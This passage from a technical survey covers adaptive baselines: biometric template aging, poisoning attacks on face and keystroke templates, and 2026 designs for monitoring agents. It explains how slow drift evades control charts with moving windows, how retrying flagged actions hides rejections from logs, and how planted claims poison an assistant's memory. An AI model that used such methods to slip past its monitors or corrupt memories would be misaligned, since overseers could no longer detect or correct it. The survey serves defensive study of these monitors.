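Suppose that the distances follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.06, and that aging raises their mean from 0.17 to 0.20:

| | Before aging | After aging |
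|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, all attempts | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| Share of attempts rejected | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean distance in the log | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Rejections in the log | none | none |

In this example, rejections increase by about 155 percent, close to the figure from Notre Dame, but the log contains none of them. The mean distance in the log rises by only three-quarters of the true amount, because the missing attempts have the largest distances and are more common after aging.

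Repeat attempts hide even more, because a rejected traveler can try again, perhaps opening his eyes wider, and the log records only the successful attempt. In the example, the share of people who need a second attempt would grow from 4.8 to 12.2 percent, which would be the clearest sign of trouble. Before 2015, NIST had no record of which attempt had succeeded, so it couldn't see such an increase. Travelers who gave up and went to another checkpoint left no score for that visit.

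Grother and colleagues accept that the missing scores lower their estimate, but say the effect is small. The cutoff removed between 3 and 8 percent of the relevant comparisons. When Bowyer and Ortiz applied the same cutoff to their own data, the aging rate fell by about 15 percent, from 0.000035 to 0.000030 per day. The cutoff would have to reduce the measured rate by about 98 percent to reconcile the NEXUS result with Notre Dame's original rate, and by about 94 percent to reconcile it with Notre Dame's lower rate.

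They also argue that a traveler whose iris was changing should show rising distances before the last successful match. This is a good answer for people who crossed the border often and changed gradually. It doesn't cover people who crossed rarely or changed quickly, since they might disappear from the log without first showing a rise. The average might not change much if only a few such people were missing.

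Bowyer's critique is therefore right about an important limit of the log, which can't show that false rejections stayed rare and could have revealed aging more easily than ruled it out. But the critique doesn't restore support for Notre Dame's finding that irises themselves change quickly. For that finding to hold, the missing data would have to distort the log far more than either side's figures suggest, and the change in dilation explains much of the original result. Bowyer goes too far in concluding that NIST should withdraw the report.

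Work from other groups leans toward NIST's finding of little lasting change in irises. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* cites results from Michigan State, Clarkson, West Virginia and Warsaw in support of Notre Dame's position. Grother and colleagues at NIST point out that several of these papers named dilation or image quality as possible causes. In the Warsaw study, matches also worsened less between two and nine years than in the first two, which is odd if aging is steady. By their count, six studies, including their own, found little sign of lasting change. However, they are a party to the dispute, and some of those studies also used operational logs, which may have similar gaps. Identity Week's *Iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016) describes a later paper in which Ortiz and Bowyer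 warn against trusting such logs just because they are large.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as template aging. Notre Dame follows an international standard that counts any rise in errors over time, whether it comes from the body, the way people present themselves or the sensor. NIST counted only irreversible changes to a healthy iris. The cause makes little difference to someone stuck at a border gate, but the operator needs to know it to choose a remedy. A new template will help if the iris has changed, but if the lighting varies, the new template will soon fail too, and the operator should fix the lights.

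An agent monitor can have the same blind spot. If its operators keep full records only of the tasks it accepted, they can't tell from those records how many harmless tasks it flagged. If the agent retried each flagged action until one passed, the records would look even healthier, because they would contain a success for almost every task.

### How agencies replace an old template

The evidence on faces supports replacing templates on a schedule. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka conclude that aging is essentially unavoidable and that only scheduled re-capture, as with a new passport photo, can mitigate it. Identity documents typically expire after five to ten years, and Deb and colleagues argue that this period should take account of how well face recognition performs. For irises, MITRE's *Biometric Aging* states that more frequent re-enrollment would be necessary if irises changed, but it found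 no clear trend that would point to aging.

US federal employees and contractors carry a Personal Identity Verification card, which holds fingerprints and a facial image. The standard for these cards, FIPS 201-3 (2022), limits each card to six years. An agency may reuse previously collected biometrics on a new card if that card will expire within 12 years of their collection, so one set of samples can serve for two consecutive full-term cards. The standard also allows agencies to collect new samples sooner to reduce the effects of aging.

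The 12-year limit fits the fingerprint evidence, since Yoon and Jain found stable accuracy for that long. It looks too long for faces, since the programs that Deb and colleagues tested in 2017 kept their 99 percent rate for 8.5 to 10.5 years. Better software has probably closed some of this gap, but an agency using older software would have reason to take new photographs earlier.

To get a replacement card, a cardholder normally has to match the old record, even if the issuer has also taken new samples. The issuer compares the person with biometrics on the card or in the enrollment record before releasing the new card. If the comparison fails, or if no stored biometrics are available, the person has to present two identity documents. An operator inspects them and compares the person with the facial image in the enrollment record and the photograph on the new card. If the issuer has no biometric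 record of the person at all, it has to repeat the original identity check and registration.

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Special Publication 800-63-4 (2025), take a similar approach to accounts for online services. At the highest of the three levels of identity assurance, an applicant must attend a supervised check on site, and the provider must keep a biometric sample. If someone later claims to have lost access to the account, the provider can compare them with that sample. The provider must also notify the account holder whenever anyone recovers the account, so the rightful owner has a chance to object.

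For logging in, the guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 and require a physical device, such as a security key or a registered phone, along with the biometric. The device requirement limits what an impostor gains by replacing a template, unless the impostor also gets a new device at the same visit.

### When the identity check fails

Re-enrollment protects well against gradual drift. The new template comes from one supervised session, so samples accepted in everyday use don't affect it. An impostor who occasionally gets through a gate can't use those successes to move the template toward his own face. The identity documents also provide evidence from outside the biometric system.

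The weakness of re-enrollment is that it depends on a single identity check. An impostor who passes that check can replace the whole reference with one sample, however different he is from the rightful owner, whereas slowly poisoning an average takes many accepted points. From then on, he will match the template well, and his scores will look like those of any newly enrolled person.

The obvious way for an impostor to get enrolled is through the fallback for failed matches. Suppose an agency replaces 100,000 cards a year, and 1 percent of the rightful holders fail the comparison because their templates have aged or the new samples are poor. Ten impostors also apply. If the software falsely matches one impostor in 10,000, it will almost certainly reject all ten. An operator then has to use documents and an old photograph to pick them out from about 1,000 genuine people. If the operator wrongly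 approves one impostor in ten, the agency will enroll one of them, and even a perfect matching program wouldn't have prevented it.

Aging makes this worse. If 3 percent of rightful holders fail to match instead of 1 percent, the operator sees about 3,000 genuine people alongside the same ten impostors and has more reason to assume that a failed match is harmless. A failed match can come from an impostor or from a rightful holder whose template is too old, so the system becomes less able to tell them apart as the need for a new template grows.

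Agencies can reduce this problem by re-enrolling people while the old template still works. After six years, software could still recognize 99 percent of the faces in Best-Rowden and Jain's study, so an agency could require a match from nearly everyone and examine the remaining 1 percent closely. A bridge test compares a proposed reference with the current one before replacing it, and a monitor for agents would need its own version. Keeping the old template also helps, because an investigator can return to it if someone disputes the change.

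If someone's biometric template has been swapped, the system will reject them the next time they try to use it, and they are likely to complain, which would reveal the swap. Replacing an agent's baseline prompts no such complaint, because the earlier version of the agent is no longer running and so can't be rejected.

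## Biometric templates that update themselves

Official re-enrollment happens only every few years, but a phone collects new samples whenever its owner unlocks it, often dozens of times a day. Some systems use these samples to keep the template current. This practice, which researchers call self-update, turns the template into an adaptive baseline.

### From accepted sample to new template

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, describe a simple version. At enrollment, the system turns n images of a person into lists of numbers and stores their average, c, as the template. When someone later claims to be that person, the system measures the distance d between the new sample, x, and the template. It then converts the distance into a matching score:

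s = 1/(1 + d)

A perfect match scores 1. The system lets the person in if the score reaches an acceptance threshold. If the score also reaches an update threshold, the sample changes the template:

new c = c + (x − c)/n

With ten enrolled images, the template moves one-tenth of the way toward the new sample. Kloft and Laskov analyzed the same rule, and n can again either grow with each update or stay fixed.

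The update threshold is usually stricter than the acceptance threshold, to keep doubtful samples out of the template. This also slows adaptation to real changes in the owner. Suppose the system accepts samples within a distance of 1 from the template but updates only from those within 0.6. The owner's face has changed, so his samples now lie around 0.7 from the template in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The system still accepts 93 percent of them, but only the 31 percent closest to the template can update it, and their average distance is 0.47 rather than 0.7.

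If the system used a single threshold for accepting samples and for updating the template, it would update the template with every sample it accepted. The template would adapt faster to changes in the owner, but it would also incorporate samples from every impostor who got in. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) reports that current systems generally use a single threshold so that they can keep up with changes in their users.

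A system can also store several templates per person instead of one average. It can then add new samples to this gallery or replace old ones with them. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) notes that impostors' samples can get into a gallery despite a strict update threshold. It proposes keeping very few templates per person, which saves memory and may make such errors less likely.

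All these updates are automatic, unlike supervised updates, which researchers define in different ways. Giot and colleagues call an update supervised if it is guaranteed to contain no impostor data. Lovisotto and colleagues use the word for any update that requires extra evidence of identity, such as the PIN or password that Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, requests before updating. That is a weaker guarantee, since someone else may know the PIN.

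### How much updating helps

*Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks* (Wang, Serwadda and colleagues, 2012) cites research showing that frequent updates can improve a biometric system's performance. The size of the gain is harder to establish. The keystroke study by Giot and colleagues can't be used to measure it, because the study had no frozen template for comparison. Biggio and colleagues set their update threshold so strictly that most people's templates never changed in the test without attackers, so those people can't have gained anything from self-update.

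The way researchers summarize a system's scores can also reverse their verdict on it. When judged session by session, the keystroke system declined so quickly that its update method seemed to need improvement, yet the running average of the same scores made it seem to cope quite well with aging. However, when Giot and colleagues compared two settings of the update threshold, the same one did better on all three summaries. A comparison between two update rules may therefore be more trustworthy than a claim that either solves template aging.

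The order of the test samples also affects the results. If all the owner's samples come before the first impostor's, the results should be very good, because the template can adapt to its owner undisturbed. If the impostors come first, the results should be poor, because the template may absorb their samples before the owner appears. Giot and colleagues, who make these predictions, consider a random order more realistic, provided that researchers try several proportions of impostors.

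They also found that most studies ignored the dates of the samples. Such a study may update a template with a person's later samples before testing it on earlier ones, which can't happen in real use. Results from such studies of typing therefore provide little evidence about template aging.

The impostors in these evaluations are ordinary people who present their own faces or typing rhythms. They don't choose their samples to move the template, so a good result against them is not evidence that the system resists poisoning.

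### Poisoned face and keystroke templates

Biggio and colleagues tested deliberate poisoning on webcam images of 40 people, with 60 images per person taken over two sessions about two weeks apart. For each person, they used ten images for the template, ten to set the thresholds and 40 for testing. They set the acceptance threshold to admit about 1 percent of impostors, and the update threshold to admit none of the impostors in the threshold-setting images. The system compared faces using PCA, the statistical method behind the Abilene traffic monitor. Even without an attack, it was not very accurate and rejected several people in more than half of their own attempts.

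The attacker knew the victim's template, both thresholds and the update rule, and could show fake faces to the camera. He wanted the system to accept his own undisguised face as the victim's. Only his samples updated the template during the attack. Biggio and colleagues ran this attack for all 1,560 combinations of attacker and victim.

With n fixed at ten, most attackers completely replaced the victim's template within 10 to 20 samples, but they could get in sooner. After five samples, the system accepted the attacker's own face in 10 to 20 percent of attempts. The victim still got in about as often as before, and so would have had little reason to complain. After ten samples, the attacker's acceptance rate was close to 50 percent for most victims, and the victims' own rate had dropped considerably.

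Poisoning was much slower when n grew with each update. By the bounds on centroid monitors, a shift that takes 20 samples with n fixed at ten takes at least 64 if the average keeps every sample. Even so, the attacker's chance of acceptance rose significantly within the first few samples. Starting with five enrolled images instead of ten halved the number of samples the attacker needed, whether n was fixed or growing.

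The strict update threshold kept most people's templates from adapting to genuine changes, but it didn't stop an attacker who could tailor his samples to pass it.

*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports that poisoning can also succeed when the attacker knows less, as real attackers usually would, and when the system stores several templates per person or uses other matching methods.

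*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker who had only a photograph similar enough to the victim's template to pass the update threshold. He needed 14 fake faces to replace the template. In a similar example in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017), an attacker with full knowledge needed nine. Each example covers a single attacker and victim, so the difference is only a rough guide to how many more fake faces an attacker needs without full knowledge.

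The choice of photograph may also have made the attack easier. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the 2013 study gave the attacker whichever available image was closest to the victim's template. A real attacker couldn't make that choice without knowing the template.

According to Roli and colleagues, an attack is less likely to lock the victim out if the system keeps several templates per person. This is convenient for the victim, but a victim who isn't locked out is less likely to make the complaint that would expose the impostor.

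Poisoning can also damage a system more broadly. Wang and colleagues attacked the templates of a keystroke system, using a public dataset and some of the most accurate verification methods available. Before the attack, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 9.9 to 18.9 percent. Afterward, it was 19.1 to 63.6 percent, depending on which template they steered the attack toward.

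Random guessing would give a rate of 50 percent, so in the worst cases the system did worse than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that template updates need new ways to verify that a sample is genuine.

### Modern face recognition

Neural networks recognize faces far more accurately than PCA, but that didn't prevent poisoning. Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks with equal error rates between 0.9 and 3.0 percent before any attack. Each template started with ten samples. The system used the same threshold to accept samples and to update templates, and it kept every accepted sample permanently.

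The attacker knew the network and the update rule and had one photograph of the victim, but didn't know the template. He could alter his appearance in front of the camera but couldn't send images directly to the software. The attack succeeded if the system came to accept more than half of the images of his undisguised face. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the disguises on photographs for 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim and didn't test them in front of a real camera.

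They also varied how the system compared a new sample with the template. It used the average of the stored samples, the closest stored sample, or a support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the owner's samples. In some tests, recent samples counted for more than older ones. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks:

| Comparison | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
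|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Closest sample, equal weights | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Closest sample, recent samples count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine, equal weights | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine, recent samples count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

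Comparing with the closest sample was the least secure choice. One hostile sample has little effect on an average of 11 samples, but it can be the closest match to the attacker's face. Giving recent samples more weight, which should help a template follow its owner, made the average much easier to poison in three attempts. The support vector machine was an exception after ten attempts, when this weighting lowered the attacker's success rate.

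The owner would probably not have noticed, because the system rejected them only slightly more often as the attack progressed. The system in the 2013 study by Biggio and colleagues, however, rejected victims in more than 40 percent of attempts after five hostile samples and more than 90 percent after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier system's smaller enrollment set and its discarding of old samples, which eventually removed the victim from the template.

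Discarding old samples has an advantage that these experiments didn't measure. Suppose a template is an average with n fixed at ten, and an attacker has moved it but the owner can still get in. If the attack stops and the owner's next ten samples all update the template, it moves 65 percent of the way back. A system that keeps every sample and compares new ones with the closest stored one retains the attacker's samples no matter how often the owner logs in.

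A limit on failed attempts might not help much either. When attackers used what they had learned from other people's templates to judge which samples would pass, the system accepted about four in five of the samples they expected to pass. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, allows five failures before it requires a passcode. Few of these attackers would have failed five times in a row.

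The attack was far less successful when the attacker prepared it on a different network from the target's. After ten attempts, it worked for between 5 and 30 percent of pairs, and about 15 percent overall. In most failures, the system never accepted a hostile sample. Keeping the network secret therefore helps, but these attackers could still learn from the target system what it tended to accept, and they might have done worse otherwise.

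### Checking the direction of updates

Kloft and Laskov's rule of stopping updates when false alarms increase would do little against this attack, because false rejections of the owner hardly increase. The rule also needs a separate set of genuine samples from each user, which Lovisotto and colleagues say an authentication system doesn't have.

Russu describes another check, template sanitization, which compares the current template with the one from a fixed number of updates earlier. If the template has moved too far, the system restores the older version and can alert an administrator. If n is fixed at five, each hostile sample can move the template by up to a fifth of the update radius (the greatest distance at which a sample can change the template), so four samples can move it by up to 0.8 radii. To catch an attack at that speed, the limit on movement over four updates has to be below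 0.8 radii.

In the one case Russu presents, the check detected the attack after four hostile updates. He concedes that smaller steps could evade it, though the attacker would need many more of them. Like the weekly comparisons in the Abilene experiments, the check sets no limit on the total distance from the original.

Lovisotto and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates instead of their size. Their check draws an arrow between the template's average and each new sample, then measures how closely two consecutive arrows, u and v, align:

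cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the arrows (3, 1) and (2, 1) give 0.99, while (3, 1) and (−1, 2) give −0.14. An attacker has to keep pulling the template toward his own face, so his updates should align closely, whereas an owner's everyday variation should point in many directions. When two consecutive updates align too closely, the system removes them from the template.

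The formula divides by the length of each arrow, so taking smaller steps doesn't by itself hide their direction. This is an advantage over template sanitization, at least until the steps become so small that ordinary variation dominates.

However, honest changes can have a direction too. If someone grows a beard, many of his new samples will differ from the old template in the same way. Lovisotto and colleagues tested for this with 1,132,994 legitimate updates, which they grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They report equal error rates, at which the check misses the same share of hostile pairs as it wrongly flags among legitimate ones:

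| Legitimate change | Equal error rate across three networks |
|---|---|
| Pose | 4.0–6.3% |
| Age | 4.5–7.1% |
| Facial hair | 4.8–7.6% |
| Glasses and sunglasses | 11.3–14.6% |
| All changes together | 5.4–7.9% |

At these settings, the check detected over 99 percent of attacks by the second attempt, when the system accepted the attacker's own face less than 6 percent of the time. This detection rate is higher than the error rates for pairs would suggest, so the first steps of an attack may be easier to recognize than the later ones.

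If the check wrongly flags 7.7 percent of pairs and the errors are independent, there is a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten comparisons. A false alarm discards an update but doesn't lock the owner out, so occasional ones do little harm. But the check is most likely to discard updates when someone's appearance has changed in a consistent way, which is when updating the template matters most.

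The attack that generated the hostile sequences didn't account for the check, so the 99 percent figure doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who knew about it. The sequences were also uninterrupted, whereas on a real phone the owner's samples would often fall between the attacker's, and comparing consecutive updates might then miss the pattern.

The threshold for this check also depends on the network. When Lovisotto and colleagues set it on VGG16 and applied it to ResNet-50, one of the two error rates rose to 13.9 percent overall and to 27 percent for glasses. Other transfers went better, but anyone who replaces the network should set the threshold again, as Shire and Kim found for their probes.

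For a self-improving agent, the direction of updates would be an even weaker clue to an attack. An agent that learns to handle longer tasks may average more tool calls month after month, so its legitimate updates would keep moving in one direction, just as an attacker's do.

### Asking for a second credential

Every check so far relies on the samples themselves, but a passcode provides separate evidence of who supplied them. Apple described self-update in *Face ID Security* (2017), yet two years later *A novel classification-selection approach* reported no known real face verification product that used it.

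Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two kinds of update. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new sample's numerical representation if the quality is good enough, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it. This kind of update doesn't require a passcode.

The other kind of update occurs when Face ID fails to recognize a face but the match is above a certain threshold, and the user immediately enters the passcode. Face ID then captures the face again and adds the result to its enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it. Apple says the two processes let Face ID keep up with dramatic changes in facial hair or makeup while minimizing false acceptances.

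The passcode matters because a near miss, like a failed match at re-enrollment, can come from the owner or from a stranger. Suppose that of 1,000 near misses, 950 come from owners and 50 from strangers. If the system learned from all of them, 5 percent of its updates would come from the wrong person. Suppose also that the correct passcode follows 855 of the owners' near misses but only one of the strangers'. If the system updates only in these cases, the share of wrong updates falls to about 0.1 percent.

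This evidence lets the system learn from a sample it would otherwise have to reject. A stricter update threshold can't do that, because it reduces the risk of a bad update only by ignoring larger changes.

But Face ID can update without a passcode after a successful match, and a gradual attack works through samples that the system accepts. Face ID's main protection against such an attack is that the new data expires. Lovisotto and colleagues compare their update rule to Face ID's, but in their experiments every accepted sample stayed in the template permanently, so their success rates don't measure how Face ID would perform under attack.

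A passcode also fails if the wrong person knows it. *Multiple enrollments in facial recognition* (Mostafa, Gernoth and Ho, 2019), a patent assigned to Apple, addresses this. After a correct passcode, the system can learn from a face that was too different to unlock the phone, but it limits how different the face can be so that someone who knows the passcode can't simply add their own. Apple's products may work differently from the design in the patent.

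The patent also describes a trial period for new templates. A new template might have to match, for example, 45 of the next 50 unlock attempts. It joins the stored set only if it outperforms the weakest original enrollment template over those attempts. A stranger's face should fail this trial as long as the owner makes most of the attempts, but a sample between the two faces, the kind a gradual attack relies on, might pass.

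This design keeps the original enrollment templates until someone resets the device, so updates can add or remove only later templates. This limits drift if each new sample must be within a set distance of the originals. If a sample only has to be close to any stored template, including recent additions, small changes can add up beyond that distance. The patent's wording allows either rule.

A passcode is enough to confirm a phone's owner after he shaves off his beard, because he is still the same person. An agent's access keys don't show whether its behavior is still safe, since an agent that has picked up a harmful habit usually still has them.

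## Agent monitors that try to separate honest from hostile change

Credentials can't show that a change in an agent's behavior is harmless, so several designs published in 2026 use other evidence, such as whether the change resembles known attacks, where a new memory came from, or how the agent behaved long before the change. The monitor described first uses none of this evidence, but its designers tested it directly against slow, deliberate drift.

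### Control charts for groups of learning agents

A control chart is an old method for spotting faults in manufacturing. It tracks one measurement over time and raises an alarm when a new value is too far from the mean of a reference period, traditionally more than three of that period's standard deviations. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies this method to groups of agents that learn from one another.

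Five simulated agents built on GPT-4o mini had 50 questions to answer. The correct answers to 40 of them stayed the same, while the answers to the other ten changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Each agent started with the answers to a different share of the questions and learned the rest by asking the other agents. The monitor compared the agents' answers over time and reduced the state of the whole group to a single number.

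When the chart took its limits from a fixed baseline, steps 100 to 300, this number soon drifted below the lower limit, and the alarm kept going off although the agents were only learning. Helm and colleagues therefore reject fixed baselines for such groups. When the chart instead took its limits from the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them. Stopping the agents from learning was not a solution, because agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance.

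The researchers then made one agent turn hostile at step 400, giving a planted answer with a probability that rose to 75 percent. The chart raised several alarms in a row when the rise took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the limits moved with the group and the attack went largely undetected. The slow attack also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

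Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple rule that imitated how the agents passed on answers, so that they could repeat each condition 100 times. The slow attack set off fewer alarms than a faster one at every threshold they tried. At a threshold of five standard deviations, it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

A chart of this kind also has little time to catch a sudden change. Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift has filled the reference window, the alarm rate returns to its ordinary level. The alarms can fade much sooner, because the window includes the flagged steps. If the measurement jumps by four standard deviations and stays there, the chance of an alarm is 84 percent at first, 43 percent after 10 steps, 14 percent after 20 and under 1 percent after 40. The new values raise the mean, and the mixture of old and new values widens the limits.

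Helm and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough hostile agents can shift the group by any amount up to some ceiling, and can keep the alarm rate as close to normal as desired by taking long enough. The proof assumes that without an attack the measurements are independent and keep the same distribution. They acknowledge that this isn't true even in their own simulation, but expect the result to hold under weaker conditions.

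They conjecture, without proof, that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and detect all hostile drift. They also state that a fixed baseline detects hostile drift, but their proof covers only its false alarms, and in Hong's robot experiments every detector with a fixed baseline missed a swinging error.

In larger simulations, the slow attack could spread widely without raising more alarms. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 hostile agents planted their answer in the memories of 57 percent of the others, while the alarm rate was lower than in matching runs without an attack. But with only 50 questions in circulation, a single hostile agent reached all the others and, in networks of at least 1,000 agents, raised the alarm rate by 40 to 80 percent.

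Helm and colleagues calculated the number for each step in their charts from the whole run, including later steps. A live monitor wouldn't have that advantage. It would have to fix its scale during a reference period, and an attacker active then could influence everything measured afterward.

### Separate rates for attacks and normal behavior

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to tell hostile drift from honest drift in groups of agents that exchange messages. It calculates two signals in each round. The attack signal compares the round's distance from known attacks with its distance from normal traffic. The normal signal measures how far the main message has moved from the average of normal messages over the last 20 rounds.

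Each signal controls how fast one part of the monitor learns, and the monitor raises that part's learning rate when the signal rises. Three classifiers learn to recognize attacks at a fast rate, normally 0.001. The center of the normal-behavior baseline is a moving average that updates at a slow rate, normally 0.0001, which is 1/500 of the rate in the tool-call example.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the design with five agents that answer questions using a shared memory. In round 55, the honest agents received two new tools, which changed their normal behavior. In the same round, the fifth agent began flooding the memory with misleading content.

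| Round | Attack signal | Normal signal | Baseline's update rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00010 | 3.6% |
| 55 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.00038 | 3.9% |
| 56 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.00026 | 4.1% |
| 58 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00013 | 3.7% |
| 61 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00010 | 3.6% |

The monitor's success rate against the attack recovered from 72.1 percent in round 55 to 87.4 percent in round 61. A comparison detector that learned everything at a single rate flagged the new tools as suspicious, and its false-positive rate reached 18.3 percent.

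That gap exaggerates the benefit of using two rates, because the comparison detector also lacked the drift signals and a test for unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using a version of OpenEvoShield with equal rates. Its false-positive rate was 7.2 percent in the middle of the full test and 8.5 percent at the end, compared with 4.2 and 4.8 percent for the normal version. Separate rates therefore seem to prevent a little over 40 percent of the false alarms, though the results have no error bars.

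It is less clear that the moving baseline helped. In the published algorithm, the center moves once per round. From round 55 to round 61, the update rates add up to roughly 0.0013, so the center covered only about 0.1 percent of the distance to the new behavior. Even 100 rounds at the normal rate would cover only 1 percent. The baseline barely moved during the test, so its movement can't explain why the new tools caused so few false alarms.

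A likelier explanation is another part of the monitor, a small language model that reads each agent's recent messages and scores how normal they look. After the tools arrived, it gave the honest agents an average score of 0.87 out of 1 and the attacker 0.19. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the scorer and the moving baseline, the false-positive rate rose to 11.3 percent in the middle of the test and 14.5 percent at the end. They didn't remove either one alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

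A baseline this slow would follow honest change very slowly but resist gradual poisoning fairly well, like a window of 10,000 in Kloft and Laskov's analysis. However, the baseline updates faster when normal messages seem to change, so an attacker who could influence those messages might speed it up at the wrong moment.

The design's weakest assumption is that, after each round, the classifiers can learn from a correct label for whether an attack occurred. Researchers have these labels in a simulation, but an operator who had them for every round would have little need for the monitor.

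The full test lasted 100 rounds in three planned phases. The first 30 rounds were stable, the next 40 brought a new attack variant every five rounds while normal behavior shifted, and the last 30 introduced unfamiliar kinds of attack. OpenEvoShield detected 62 percent of the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 19 percent for the single-rate detector. This is good evidence that it can cope with new attacks as normal behavior changes, but little evidence that it can cope with gradual drift attacks, because none of the attackers knew about the monitor or tried to move its baseline.

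### Recent evidence or trusted sources

An assistant with a long-term memory faces a similar choice each time it receives new information about its user. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded a preference for detailed technical explanations. Weeks later, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been sarcastic. An attacker may also have planted the statement in a document.

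CAPTURE protects the assistant's memory and doesn't score its behavior, so it isn't a monitor in the usual sense. But a stored preference is like a baseline because the system has to decide whether new evidence justifies replacing it.

Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with two simpler methods on 480 simulated histories from 96 users. One method favors recent evidence, whatever its source. The other uses only provenance (the channel through which a claim arrived), accepting claims from the user and rejecting those from documents or tools.

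| Method | Genuine changes followed | Successful poisoning | Successful poisoning by an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent evidence | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Provenance only | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

Trusting recent evidence kept up with the user's genuine changes but let in more than half of the poison. Trusting only provenance kept out most of the poison but missed about a quarter of the genuine changes. Provenance worked best when a planted claim came directly from a document, where 4.8 percent of poisoning attempts succeeded. When users pasted a passage containing the claim into the conversation, 43.6 percent succeeded, because the claim seemed to come from the user. With CAPTURE, 7.0 percent of attempts succeeded in the first case and 17.5 percent in the second.

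No clever combination of recency and provenance can avoid this trade-off entirely. Let δ be the total variation distance between genuine and planted claims, judged only by those two features. It is 0 if the claims look identical and 1 if their features never overlap. Hossain and colleagues prove that for any rule using only these features,

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine claims rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

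If δ is 0, for example, no rule can do better than accepting everything or rejecting everything, and either way the two error rates add up to 100 percent. A separate test with 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted claims gave an estimated δ of 0.335, so the error rates had to add up to at least 66.5 percent. The provenance rule accepted 20.8 percent of the planted claims and rejected 45.6 percent of the genuine ones, which add up to about the estimated limit.

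CAPTURE gets around the limit by using more information, namely the whole history of the conversation. It then chooses among six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict a belief to one setting, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect the assistant's answers, and CAPTURE discards it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Quarantine accounts for 58 percent of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked.

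CAPTURE also stores lasting traits, preferences tied to one setting and short-term goals separately, and its confidence in each fades at a different rate. After nine days without new support, the basic fading rule leaves 91 percent of the confidence in a lasting trait, 41 percent for a preference tied to one setting and 1 percent for a short-term goal. Overwriting a lasting trait takes at least two statements from the user in different sessions, or three in the same session.

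Much of the improvement over the simple methods came from training on labeled examples. A more ordinary neural network trained the same way followed 82.1 percent of genuine changes and let in 15.9 percent of the poison, so CAPTURE's own structure contributed only the last few percentage points of improvement.

CAPTURE's security advantage disappeared against an attacker who had a copy of its trained weights and could use them to word a planted claim. Its poisoning rate more than doubled, to 24.7 percent, while the provenance rule's rose only to 22.1 percent. The difference of 2.6 points has a 95 percent interval from −1.9 to 7.2, so it isn't clear which method is safer against such an attacker. CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more genuine changes.

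Attackers without the weights succeeded less often. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about CAPTURE's design wrote 240 attacks, of which 18.3 percent succeeded against CAPTURE and 26.3 percent against the provenance rule. An operator using CAPTURE would therefore have good reason to keep the trained weights secret.

Hossain and colleagues also included gradual honest change, in which a preference shifted over three to five pieces of evidence. CAPTURE handled this better than either simple method. Slow attacks are harder, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved them. Attempts that repeated a small shift over many turns made up 21 percent of the successful poisonings, but this share doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed. The histories were also only 12 to 20 turns long, with a typical gap of eight hours, so they could hardly include an attack that takes months.

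To test CAPTURE on real behavior, the researchers recorded 40 people using an assistant for two to three weeks, then replayed their histories with planted claims added. Poisoning succeeded in 12 percent of attempts against CAPTURE, 15 percent against the provenance rule and 43 percent against the method that trusts recent evidence. With only 240 attempts, the gap between 12 and 15 percent could easily be due to chance.

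CAPTURE relies on users' answers about whether their preferences have changed. Users know this, and the analysis assumes that an attacker can't tamper with their answers. A self-improving agent may lack such a source of truth, because its operator may not know whether a new way of working is safe until someone has examined it.

### Keeping an older reference

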